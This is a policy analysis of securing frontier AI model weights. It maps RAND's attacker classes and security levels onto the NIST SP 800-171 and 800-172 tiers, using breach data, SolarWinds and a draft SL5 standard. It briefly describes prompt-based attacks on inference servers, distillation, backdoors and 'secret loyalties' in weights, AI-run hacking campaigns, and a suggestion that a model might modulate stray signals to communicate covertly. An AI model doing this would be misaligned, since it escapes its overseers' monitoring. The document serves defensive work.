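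The largest increase in budget is from OC4 to OC5. An OC5 operation has 100 times the budget of an OC4 operation and ten times the staff. RAND also makes a weaker claim about SL5 than about the lower levels. It says SL1 to SL4 systems can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, or most of them, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

### How RAND judged who could do what

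RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. It compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. For each one, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation of a given class would succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). An attack counts as a success if it helps the intruder get closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

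RAND used the scores to help assign defenses to levels. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so measures against it belong in SL3. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds of discussion with the experts, without a strict formula.

The scores assume a target with only basic security, so they don't show how an attacker would fare against a company that meets SP 800-172. An attack that scores 5 might become very difficult at such a company, or it might remain easy.

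The scores also cover only one attempt. A score of 2 means a 20–40% chance of success, which rises to 49–78% over three independent attempts, and a determined state will probably try more than three times.

Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the 38 methods, and RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Two of the methods they disagreed about most were access to large numbers of undisclosed software flaws and reading stray signals from hardware, both of which matter most at the top of the scale. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation.

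Better data may not exist. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that its scores may well be too low, and a count of known cases would be lower still. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The scores also date from 2024, before the latest AI models could help attackers.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same framework to the techniques behind AI progress, with 44 attack methods and five matching levels. It also relied on expert consultations, so it doesn't independently confirm the original scores.

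### What RAND says about the NIST standards

RAND includes existing government standards in its lists of measures for the upper levels:

| Level | Government standard in RAND's list | Number of independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | SP 800-171 or equivalent, and in future CMMC Level 3 | Two |
| SL4 | FedRAMP High | Four |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information | Eight |

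This list includes the enhanced tier only through CMMC Level 3. RAND presumably wrote "future" because the Defense Department hadn't yet finalized the CMMC rule.

A company that met both standards would still fall short of SL3, because RAND's list for that level also includes dedicated devices for storing weights, software that makes the weights hard to copy, frequent sweeps of the premises for intruders, and tests by an elite outside team. Some SL3 measures, such as decoys and approval by more than one person, are in SP 800-172 but not in CMMC Level 3.

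RAND's placement applies to the Defense Department's selection from the 2021 edition. Revision 3 came out two years after RAND's report and is much longer, so an agency that selected most of its requirements would get more protection than RAND was considering. RAND also warns that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so meeting the listed standards does not certify an organization at SL3.

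### Where SP 800-172's attacker belongs on the scale

The case that SP 800-172 assumes an OC5 attacker rests on NIST's wording. An operation with a thousand experts and a billion dollars fits every part of the APT definition, from creating its own opportunities to combining cyber, physical and deceptive methods, and NIST didn't exclude operations of that scale. SP 800-172 also requires protection for boot firmware and checks for counterfeit components, which would be unlikely requirements in a document aimed mainly at ordinary espionage. Its assumption that some intruders will get through makes the most sense against the most capable attackers.

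The measures themselves suggest that SP 800-172 assumes an OC4 attacker. NIST lets contractors use commercial products and outside service providers, and expects them to keep working on networks connected to the outside world. RAND wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practices could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. For SL5, RAND would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when the developer needs them for production.

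SP 800-172 protects unclassified information, which also points to OC4. The government can classify a document if it expects stealing it to be one of a rival state's few top priorities. RAND's SL5 list uses the protection given to highly classified information as its standard.

The costs are consistent with this. The Defense Department's 2019 estimate comes to very roughly $2.2 million for each affected company. That is modest against an operation with a $10 million budget, and less than a four-hundredth of the budget for OC5. A defender doesn't have to match the attacker's spending, but a gap that large leaves little reason to think the department had OC5 in mind.

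OC4 is therefore the best estimate of the attacker NIST wrote the measures for, although the definition of OC4 extends further. On RAND's scale, the CMMC Level 3 list would provide part of SL3. A broad selection from Revision 3 with strict parameters might approach SL4 in some areas, but nobody has tested this. The sources don't support a claim that SP 800-172 would provide SL5.

### What separates the top class

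RAND's scores don't show a sharp boundary between OC4 and OC5. Of the 38 methods, only military takeover of a facility scores 1 for OC4 and more than 1 for OC5. Top-priority operations (OC5) differ mainly in how often their methods work and how many they can use at once. The difference in kind is bigger between states and criminals. Nine methods score 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4, OC5 or both, although RAND's text gives the number as eight.

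The table compares RAND's scores for some of the methods with the NIST requirements that bear on them most directly:

| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Enhanced requirements that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to many undisclosed software flaws | 2 | 4 | 5 | Isolation, threat hunting, varied components, regular rebuilding |
| Tampering with products and services the company uses | 4 | 5 | 5 | Checks on provenance and authenticity |
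| Bribing an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 | Dual authorization, monitoring of accounts |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 | Dual authorization, monitoring of accounts |
| Defeating locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 3 | 5 | Control of components entering and leaving the building, in part |
| Reading signals that leak from hardware | 1 | 2 | 3 | Physical isolation, and only incidentally |

**Undisclosed flaws.** A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't begun to fix. RAND reports market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so a criminal group can afford one or two. States can get them in bulk. China, for example, requires people who find flaws to tell the government before the company responsible, and RAND expects the Chinese government to know about most of the flaws reported from China before anyone fixes them.

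NIST's requirements can't remove a flaw that no defender knows about, but they can put several barriers in the intruder's way. This works well if the intruder has working attacks against few products, as with the two unrelated firewalls. If a state instead has working attacks against 80% of products, it has a 64% chance of getting through two unrelated barriers, 41% through four and 17% through eight. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 21 barriers. This is why RAND asks for so many layers at the higher levels. NIST also describes its strategy as defense in depth, but it doesn't specify how many layers to use.

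Criminals can also attack the supply chain by corrupting a supplier's products, as RAND's score of 4 for OC3 reflects, but a state can own the supplier. RAND describes Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG and weakened the encryption machines it sold to other governments. Checking the provenance and authenticity of such a machine would not have revealed the weakness, because the machine was genuine and came straight from the manufacturer.

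**Insiders.** Dual authorization is NIST's main defense against an employee who works for someone else. It works against one dishonest administrator, but an OC4 operation has a year and a staff that includes specialists in recruiting people, so it may be able to recruit or deceive a second administrator. Some of RAND's experts argued that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this was neither necessary nor feasible. The baseline's least privilege requirement limits what each person can reach, but it doesn't limit how many people have access.

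**Physical access.** RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It also describes thieves who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and installed devices that recorded keystrokes. An enhanced requirement to control incoming components might catch altered servers in a delivery, but it is unlikely to catch a cable that a cleaner carries in. Intruders can also reach a laptop in an employee's hotel room, where the office's security doesn't help. NIST's requirements on boot firmware and device attestation are more useful there, since they may reveal changes to the laptop's software.

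**Leaking signals.** Computers leak information through radio waves, sound and small changes in power use. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room. These signals carry too little data for a thief to copy a large file, but they can reveal a short key that may unlock it. None of the nine elements that Ross and Pillitteri consider essential to addressing the APT concerns stray signals. Physical isolation may help if it happens to put the machines farther from an outside wall. RAND introduces protection against the simplest of these attacks at SL4 and more advanced measures, such as adding noise, at SL5.

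### SolarWinds

The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a US company that makes network management software, is a useful test of these requirements. Intruders whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted malicious code into updates for the company's Orion product. SolarWinds signed the updates and distributed them as usual to around 18,000 customers. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Defense Department among those affected.

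If one customer had been a contractor that had adopted the full enhanced tier, the update would have passed its provenance and authenticity checks, because it came from the real supplier with a valid signature. The contractor would then have added the new version to its list of approved software, so the malicious code would have passed device attestation too. Regular system rebuilds would have reinstalled it.

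The contractor's first real chance to stop the attack would have come when the code tried to contact its operators for instructions. If the contractor had allowed its Orion server to connect only to a short list of addresses, the message wouldn't have gone out. SP 800-171 already requires contractors to block traffic they haven't chosen to allow, so this protection doesn't depend on the enhanced tier. Isolation inside the network would have been harder to maintain, because network management software needs access to many machines.

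At some victims, the intruders then forged authentication tokens for Microsoft's cloud services, much as Storm-0558 did in 2023. Dual authorization might have made this harder if the contractor had required a second person to approve changes to its sign-in system. But if the intruders had already stolen the key that signs the tokens, they wouldn't have needed to change anything, and the contractor would have had to notice unusual activity in its accounts to detect them.

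The campaign came to light in roughly that way in December 2020, when the security company FireEye discovered it while investigating a break-in on its own network, months after the first malicious updates. This gives some support to NIST's emphasis on hunting and monitoring, but FireEye's business was investigating intrusions, and thousands of other customers had the same code on their networks and didn't find it.

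The operation is hard to classify. RAND's scores put corrupting a supplier within reach of OC3, and outsiders don't know how many people worked on the attack or what it cost, but its scale and the intruders' patience suggest at least OC4. The intruders pursued only a small fraction of the customers who had installed the code, so most of the affected companies were not priorities. RAND points out that a state that already has the tools can attack one more target at little extra cost. A contractor that no state would spend $10 million to break into may therefore still face an attack that cost that much to prepare. NIST's system of designating important programs doesn't account for this, because an agency judges the value of a contractor's information, not which software the contractor shares with more valuable targets.

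### Does it matter if the strongest attackers can still get in?

NIST could fairly reply that no standard can guarantee safety against a determined state, and that SP 800-172 doesn't claim to. RAND doesn't promise this either. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that reaching it later would require help from the national security community. RAND's later report on highly secure inference data centers is more optimistic, but only about sites with severe restrictions.

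A defense that only makes attacks more expensive can still prevent most of them. If a leading state can run over 100 OC4 operations a year but only a few at OC5, a company that can withstand OC4 is safe unless it is one of the few OC5 targets. Most defense contractors can reasonably expect not to be one of those targets.

Detection can also harm an attacker's other operations. An earlier RAND study found that zero-days remained unknown to outsiders for a median of five years after an exploit developer first found them. During that time, a state can use the same flaw against many targets. If one contractor catches it in use and reports it, the maker can fix it for everyone, and the state may lose access to other targets. This gives attackers a reason not to use their best tools on well-monitored companies unless the expected gain is worth the risk.

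The argument from cost has a weakness, though, because attackers can choose the cheapest route. Suppose a contractor's new defenses raise the cost of breaking in through the network from $500,000 to $5 million, but an administrator would copy the files for $200,000. The cheapest attack still costs $200,000. RAND likewise warns that investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for gaps in another. Under SP 800-172, an agency could select ten requirements on network security and none on insiders, and a contractor that met those ten would comply in full.

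The argument also fails for the few targets that a state wants most, since a higher price won't deter an attacker prepared to spend a billion dollars. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that Sella Nevo, lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights*, said one such target, a Manhattan Project for AI, would need only SL5 to protect it from a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

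## Do criminals and states still attack in different ways?

Criminals and states now break into companies in many of the same ways. They differ more in what they do afterward, since spies tend to stay hidden for months while criminals usually have to reveal themselves to get paid. The two NIST tiers make the most sense if the two kinds of attacker also differ in ability, but the evidence that they do is weaker than it used to be.

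### State groups and ordinary break-ins

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches, most of them between November 2024 and October 2025. State-affiliated groups appear in close to 15% of the breaches, and organized criminals account for most of the rest. Among all attackers, 31% got in through a software flaw, 16% through phishing and 13% with stolen credentials. Stolen credentials were used at some stage in 39% of breaches.

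Spies rely on software flaws more than other attackers do. According to DomainTools, a security company that summarized Verizon's 2025 edition, about 70% of breaches motivated by espionage began with an exploited flaw, compared with 20% of all breaches. This is the best evidence here for separate tiers. However, the 70% includes breaches through flaws that the victims could have patched, and the other 30% or so began with stolen passwords, phishing or other methods. A single campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies can also raise the percentage considerably.

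Spies also carry out simple attacks, so a company can lose data to a foreign government without facing an advanced one. Espionage was a motive in 23% of the breaches that Verizon classes as basic attacks on web applications, which mostly involve stolen credentials and unpatched flaws. The figure was 12% in its category for more complex intrusions. This doesn't mean that spies prefer simple methods, because ransomware makes up 77% of the complex category and lowers the share of espionage.

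*M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes a 2025 campaign against SAP NetWeaver, a widely used business software platform. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in the software before SAP fixed it in April, and six more, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups, used it after the fix was available. The intruders installed programs that let them return, then explored the network. That matches the foothold in NIST's definition of an APT, but installing the update in time would have kept the later groups from using this route.

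State groups can wait for flaws to become public because so many companies patch slowly. Verizon found that in 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they had from the US cybersecurity agency's list of those known to be exploited, and the median time to do so was 43 days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) adds that Chinese espionage groups appear to be sharing attack code and using newly announced flaws sooner. Revision 2's requirement for "timely" correction is therefore relevant to defending against spies as well as criminals.

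### Criminals with undisclosed flaws

Charrier and colleagues, who work for Google's threat intelligence group, counted 90 zero-days in 2025. They count a flaw as a zero-day if somebody exploited it before a fix was publicly available. Google attributed 42 of them to a kind of attacker. The breakdown below combines figures from Computer Weekly and SecurityWeek:

| Attacker | Attributed | Marked only as likely or possible |
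|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors | 15 | 3 |
| State espionage groups | 12 | 3 |
| Criminals seeking money | 9, including likely cases | Included in the 9 |
| Possible overlap of crime and state activity | 0 | 1 |

The entries add up to 43, so the two outlets may have counted one flaw twice. Either way, criminals exploited more than a fifth of the zero-days that Google could attribute. The number attributed to criminals was five in 2024 and ten in 2023, so it isn't rising steadily, but states aren't the only attackers using zero-days.

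The spyware vendors blur the division further by selling working attacks to customers who might not be able to develop their own, so access to a zero-day increasingly depends on money. In 2025, Google attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since it began tracking this.

These counts include only flaws that somebody caught attackers using. Google relied on its own research and on public reports that it couldn't always confirm, and it left more than half of the 90 unattributed. If states were behind all of those, the criminals' share would fall to 10%. State groups may also be undercounted because they favor firewalls, routers and other equipment at the edge of a company's network, which usually can't run the software that detects intruders.

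Analysts often attribute an attack by its resemblance to earlier ones. Mandiant links one campaign to a suspected branch of FIN11, a criminal group, because the intruders used similar malicious code and the same website for publishing stolen data as in earlier campaigns. That is reasonable evidence, but groups can copy each other's tools. A state that used only common tools and stolen passwords might be hard to identify, so the data probably understate how often states use such methods.

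### The Oracle campaign

The suspected FIN11 campaign targeted Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage finances and operations. According to Charrier and colleagues, suspicious activity began on 10 July 2025, and the intruders were exploiting at least one undisclosed flaw by 9 August, weeks before Oracle released a fix. In late September, executives at many organizations received emails claiming that the senders had stolen their data.

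Even a fully patched company could have been a victim. The baseline handles this situation badly, but the intruders here were criminals, who did not care whether an agency had designated the victim's program as critical. FIN11 or related groups have used zero-days in four of the past five years.

A count of flaws also understates how many companies such a campaign can reach. The Oracle campaign depended on one or two flaws, but the downloader the intruders installed was the malicious program Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations.

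The baseline's rule on outbound traffic, strictly applied, would have made the intruders' work harder even if no one knew about the flaw. The downloader contacted a fixed internet address to fetch a second program, which it ran in memory. As with SolarWinds, the rule would have cut the downloader off from its operators. The intruders might still have found another way to take data, for example through the web connection they had used to get in.

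### The same flaw, used for different purposes

In July 2025, criminals and suspected Chinese spies exploited the same flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a document-sharing system. Mandiant reports that the suspected spies mainly explored networks and established a foothold, while one criminal group used the flaw to install ransomware. A defender who saw only the break-in could not have told whether the intruder was a criminal or a spy.

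Dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends on a network before somebody detects them, is more revealing. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days overall, 122 days for espionage, and 7 days when the intruders announced themselves, usually with a ransom note.

Some of this gap reflects the attackers' business model rather than their skill. A ransomware gang has to contact its victim to collect money, while a spy who is noticed loses access. Criminals can still be patient when it is profitable, and the Oracle intruders waited about seven weeks after the first confirmed exploitation to send their emails. Motives also overlap, with ASIS International reporting from Verizon's 2025 data that state-sponsored groups had a financial motive in 28% of their incidents.

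### What AI changes

AI could weaken the link between an attacker's resources and what the attacker can do. In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of a campaign it labels GTG-1002, which Verizon describes as the first documented state-sponsored espionage campaign that AI largely carried out. RAND separates criminal from state operations partly by the number of staff, and if AI agents can do the work of dozens of people, a small group can attempt more. But a state can also run agents, on far more computers, so its advantage in scale may remain.

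Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught using its models maliciously between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques. Nearly all of the techniques were familiar to defenders, and fewer than 2.5% were rare, meaning that at most one known hacking program used them. Anthropic rated under 1% of the attackers as a high or critical risk. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers carry out known techniques faster and on a larger scale.

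Verizon itself warns that this conclusion may already be out of date. The data also cover only people one company caught, so they exclude attackers who avoided detection or ran a model on their own computers. Mandiant likewise did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. By August 2026, however, both criminals and spies were using ARTEX, the attack program that Roh and colleagues tested against decoys. It is open source, so neither group had to build it.

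Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, measure more directly what AI can do alone. One simulates a 32-step attack on a network. In April 2026, an AI model completed all 32 steps for the first time, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. If every step were equally hard, a 30% rate would require the model to succeed about 96% of the time at each one. Raising that to 99% would increase the chance of finishing to about 72%, so small improvements at each step can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed.

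Such tests leave out active defenders, who could notice the intruder and respond. Suppose a company had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step. The intruder would have about a 19% chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed, and a model that otherwise finished 30% of the time would succeed in only about 6% of attempts. The attacker could try again, but each failure would give the defenders something to investigate. The 5% rate is invented, and many small companies would do worse because nobody reads their logs, so the test result is more worrying for the machine shop than for a company with a staffed operations center.

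### Patience, people and physical access

States still have advantages that better software doesn't give criminals. For example, an intelligence service may want a particular secret, which gives it a reason to keep trying where a gang would move on to another company. Mandiant found that several Chinese espionage groups went after specific users or subjects, while some other intruders took whatever they could.

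States can also fund attacks that produce results years later. In a 2025 campaign, Chinese spies stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues think the spies could use the stolen material to find new flaws in the companies' products and then attack their customers. A criminal group could do this too, but it would have to pay its members while they looked for flaws.

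States and criminals also differ in how they use human agents, although the difference is not absolute. Mandiant traced 6% of the intrusions with a known entry route to malicious insiders. Most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false or stolen identities, and several stayed for more than a year. They mainly worked to earn money for the regime, but a state that can place workers for wages could also place them to steal secrets. In some cases criminals bribed contractors for passwords, which is easier than getting an agent hired, as RAND's scores also suggest.

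Criminals and states probably differ more in their ability to gain physical access. An AI agent can write a convincing email, but a person still has to carry a device past a guard. RAND's experts also saw a wide gap here.

### What this means for the baseline

People who write a baseline can no longer assume that less capable attackers will use only flaws that defenders know about. The baseline is still useful because most criminals don't need a zero-day when they can buy a stolen login. Verizon puts the typical price of access to an ordinary account at around $700. Multifactor authentication and faster patching would stop many criminals and some spies.

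But the baseline also needs measures that work against unknown flaws. SP 800-171 already has several, including restricting outbound traffic, separating systems and reviewing logs. Criminals can now exploit flaws before a patch exists, so companies have a stronger reason to meet these requirements fully instead of relying on updates.

Some of the enhanced requirements would also make sense for ordinary companies. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now deliberately attack backups so that victims can't recover without paying. That makes the enhanced tier's requirement to test backups useful to any company. Its requirement for automatic alerts is useful too, because a company has very little time to find the evidence by hand when a criminal plans to finish within a week. Moving these two requirements into the baseline would cost much less than making every contractor build a separate network.

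The case for a separate upper tier is stronger for measures against patient intruders and human agents, such as regular threat hunting and two-person approval. Even then, the value of threat hunting depends on how often it is done. If an intruder stays for 122 days and nothing else reveals them, a yearly hunt has only about a one-in-three chance of happening during the stay. A hunt every three months would always overlap with it, although the hunters would still have to recognize what they found.

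## Does the two-tier split fit the protection of model weights?

The two tiers only partly fit the protection of model weights. The baseline is a sensible defense against opportunistic criminals. But defending against organized criminals and dishonest employees already requires much of the enhanced tier, plus measures specific to weights that neither tier contains. Defending against the most capable states requires special buildings, chips and staff vetting that go well beyond both tiers.

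### How weights differ from documents

A thief who steals the drawings of a missile part still needs a factory, materials and engineers to make it, but one who steals model weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and computers to run the model. RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A thief who copies a model's weights once gets most of what the developer paid for. In 2024 RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

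The developer also can't recall stolen weights or stop them from working, whereas it can change a stolen password. RAND cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, and counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. This irreversibility weakens one of the main ideas behind SP 800-172, that defenders can still limit the damage after a break-in. With weights, they can do so only until the thief has the whole file. Catching the intruder after that may still protect the next model.

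The large size of the weights file helps the defender, because the file is slow to send out and half of it is probably useless, whereas half of a set of drawings still reveals half of the secret. The model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, which is one reason RAND concentrates on the weights.

Machines also have to read the weights constantly, whereas a manufacturer can lock its drawings away between jobs. RAND lists five settings in which developers need to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public services, and customers' own computers. In the last setting, the customer holds a copy of the weights, so the developer depends on the customer's security.

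People rarely need to read model weights. Unlike a machinist, who has to see a drawing to make the part, a researcher testing a model usually needs only its answers. Developers can therefore let staff use the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult, which isn't possible for most documents.

### Eleven routes to the weights

The table covers eleven routes, most of them from RAND's list of attack methods. The baseline column uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, and the enhanced column uses the 2025 draft of SP 800-172 by Ross and Pillitteri. The next column gives the lowest security level (SL) at which RAND lists the measure.

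| Route | Baseline | Enhanced tier | RAND's measure | Remaining gap in the two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Multifactor authentication, least privilege | Device attestation, monitoring for unusual use | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions (SL2) | An account that may read the file can usually copy it |
| Software flaws | Scanning, "timely" correction | Isolation, threat hunting, varied components | Minimal, trusted code around the weights; two independent layers of security (SL3) | No set number of layers |
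| Insiders | Screening, separation of duties | Dual authorization | Software that lets staff use weights but resists copying (SL3) | Limits on who opens a file, but not on how many people do |
| Supply chain | No supplier checks | Checks on provenance and authenticity | Suppliers as secure as the developer (SL3); code audits for hardware (SL4) | A genuine product from a compromised maker can pass |
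| Physical access | Locks, escorts for visitors | Control of components entering and leaving | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices (SL3) | No sweeps |
| Cloud provider | FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent, through clause 7012 | Whatever the agency extends to the provider | Confidential computing, when available (SL4) | The provider's hardware handles decrypted weights |
| Forgotten copies | Control and wiping of storage media | Labels that let a gateway block a file | Tracking of copies (SL2), central storage (SL3) | No limit on the number of copies |
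| Slow upload | Blocking of unapproved traffic | Control of information flows | Hardware limits on the output rate (SL4) | No cap on volume over approved connections |
| Malicious prompts | Scanning for malicious code | Penetration testing, isolation | Detection of hostile inputs (SL3) | No specific defense against prompts |
| Imitation through the public interface | None | None | Limits on queries per account, blocking of suspicious queries (SL3) | Protection for files, but not for answers |
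| Stray signals | None | Physical isolation, incidentally | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest signal attacks (SL4) | No direct requirement |

**Insiders.** Suppose 200 researchers work with a model. Under least privilege, a company may give all 200 permission to read the weights file, because their jobs involve the model. If it follows RAND's advice instead, most of them send prompts and run approved tests through restricted software, and perhaps ten can reach the file. An intruder who steals a random researcher's password then has a 5% chance of getting an account with direct access. The company gets this protection without judging which of the 200 are honest.

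RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Its experts generally agreed that companies should put significant effort into reducing insider risk.

A developer can leave attackers fewer flaws to find by reducing the amount of software that handles the weights. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". A storage server that runs only a small program for loading weights has fewer places for an intruder to look for flaws than one that also runs researchers' tools. The baseline already requires companies to disable unneeded programs. RAND's version is much stricter, and it is practical mainly because the weights have so few legitimate uses.

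A researcher may copy a model to a test server and forget the copy is there. A thief who finds that server doesn't need to attack the main storage. Developers can't properly protect a model's weights without knowing where every copy is, which is why RAND puts tracking at SL2.

Backups make weights harder to protect, because each one is another complete file to steal. But a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs a backup, and a later RAND list of 19 controls for weights includes regular backups in secure locations. The list also credits backups with helping to prevent theft, which is doubtful given the extra copies. Most of the other controls, such as encryption, role-based access and vulnerability scans, resemble the baseline.

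Some attackers may be able to write a prompt that makes the software around a model run a command. On an inference server, that software may be on the same machine as the weights. Blocking unapproved traffic doesn't prevent this attack, because the server has to accept prompts. Isolation still helps if the software that handles prompts runs on a different machine from the weights, but an agency or developer would have to know to ask for that.

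Neither tier addresses distillation, in which a customer trains another model on a model's answers, obtained through its public interface. Contractors don't normally sell the public answers based on their drawings, so the requirements don't cover this case. Limiting queries per account slows the customer down, but someone with 500 accounts can send 500 times as many. Stricter limits would also affect large legitimate customers.

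This row is also one of the least certain, because RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were or would become. An imitation may be weaker than the original, so a state that wants the full model still has a reason to steal the weights.

### Where the match breaks down

The proposal is to use the baseline against criminals and the enhanced tier against states. This works best for the least capable criminals. RAND's SL2, which is meant to protect against professional hackers who attack opportunistically, consists mainly of ordinary good practice applied everywhere. Both SL2 and the baseline include multifactor authentication, prompt updates, encryption, staff training and control of visitors. To get from the baseline to SL2, a developer would need to add a few things, including supplier reviews, outside security tests and the tracking of copies.

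The two-tier split does not fit the threat from organized crime. RAND lists CMMC Level 3 as a future step at SL3, so in its view a developer needs part of the tier that NIST wrote with states in mind just to withstand crime syndicates and insiders. Criminal groups have recently used undisclosed flaws, which supports RAND's view. A developer that met only the baseline would be exposed to a gang that could sell the weights or demand a ransom to keep them private.

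SL3 therefore overlaps with both tiers, and some of its measures, such as copy-resistant software, are in neither. A broad and strict selection of requirements from the new SP 800-172 might come close to SL4 in places, but SL4 also includes hardware limits on output, specialized hardware at every external interface, and a delay so that people can review sensitive actions. SP 800-172 has no requirements at all for some attack routes.

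RAND's framework considers only theft and imitation, while the enhanced tier, SP 800-172, also covers tampering and disruption. An intruder who alters weights may do more harm than one who copies them, for example by training the model to favor the intruder's interests in certain situations. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes separate standards for this danger, which it calls backdoors and secret loyalties. Those standards have three levels of protection instead of NIST's two, and the upper two correspond to RAND's SL4 and SL5.

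A third level would be useful against theft as well. With only two tiers, a developer that wants protection from states has the same requirements for a routine espionage operation and a billion-dollar one. If the requirements are strict enough to stop the billion-dollar operation, few developers could meet them. If they aren't, the developer's claim to be secure against states is misleading.

### An overlay built for weights

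Instead of adapting either tier, a developer can use an AI-specific overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue behind both. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have written one for RAND's top security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include security staff from AI developers and data center companies. They released version 0.1, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. The web version, last updated on 4 June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families.

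The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, and its main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a developer would get a growing share of a model's economic value from using it for research rather than selling access to customers. This lets their design disconnect the model from the outside world.

They propose a network that can link several sites but has no external connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", each within a single facility, for the machines that train, run or examine the protected models. Other research takes place in the rest of the network.

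Suppose a researcher wants to try a new training method on a protected model. She writes the code in the wider network, because the draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, and submits it for testing and a cryptographic signature. The accelerators check the signature before they run the code. Hardware caps the data rate of the connection that carries the results out, so an intruder couldn't send out the weights in a useful amount of time, even if nobody noticed. To fit legitimate results under the cap, the developer shortens them first, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. If the model itself writes code for an experiment, that code runs on confined machines outside the enclave.

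The accelerators also protect the weights from their host servers. Each accelerator receives encrypted data, blocks the server's access to the relevant memory, decrypts and processes the data, and encrypts everything again before restoring access. An intruder who controls the server should then see only encrypted data. But the intruder might combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights, so the accelerator also has to check the sequence or run only programs that the developer has verified as a whole.

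Several controls in the draft also underlie requirements in SP 800-172. The main difference is that the draft fills in blanks that NIST leaves to an agency or a contractor:

| Control | What NIST leaves blank | What the SL5 draft specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorization | The actions that need two people | Emphasis on operations involving protected models and their keys, with at least one top-level custodian for operations on weights |
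| Heterogeneity | The components that must vary | Encryption devices from two suppliers, one after the other, on each link between sites |
| Protection of boot firmware | The components and mechanisms | Accelerators in weight enclaves, using the manufacturer's keys and protected storage |
| Device authentication | The devices | Accelerators in weight enclaves |

This makes a claim to meet the draft more informative than one to meet SP 800-172. It also puts variety on the path between sites, where variety helps.

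Other controls have no close counterpart in the two tiers. The draft adapts government rules for buildings that hold highly classified intelligence. It requires racks that process protected models to have shielding that weakens stray signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues intend the shielding to guard against spies, but they also suggest that an advanced AI model might vary these signals to communicate secretly.

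Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, with more vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. These rules would be a burden in a large cluster, where hardware fails every day and each repair technician without top-level clearance would need an escort.

### What the SL5 draft leaves open

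Thiergart and colleagues are candid about how much remains unsettled. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, and say that developers would also need most controls from existing high-security baselines. Nobody can certify a company against the draft in its present form. Several of the open questions affect whether the design would work:

- **Chips.** Current commercial accelerators don't meet all the requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends partly on the server's main processor. New security features take years to design, and a developer can't add them after it has bought the chips.
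- **The data cap.** The draft sets no number for it. The right limit depends on the size of the model, and the method works only if the weights are much larger than the results that need to leave.
- **Several sites.** Enclaves can't connect directly to each other. Large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several data centers.
- **Incoming data.** Training data can contain hidden attacks. The draft requires screening, but acknowledges that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.
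- **Vetting.** A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, so developers may need government help.
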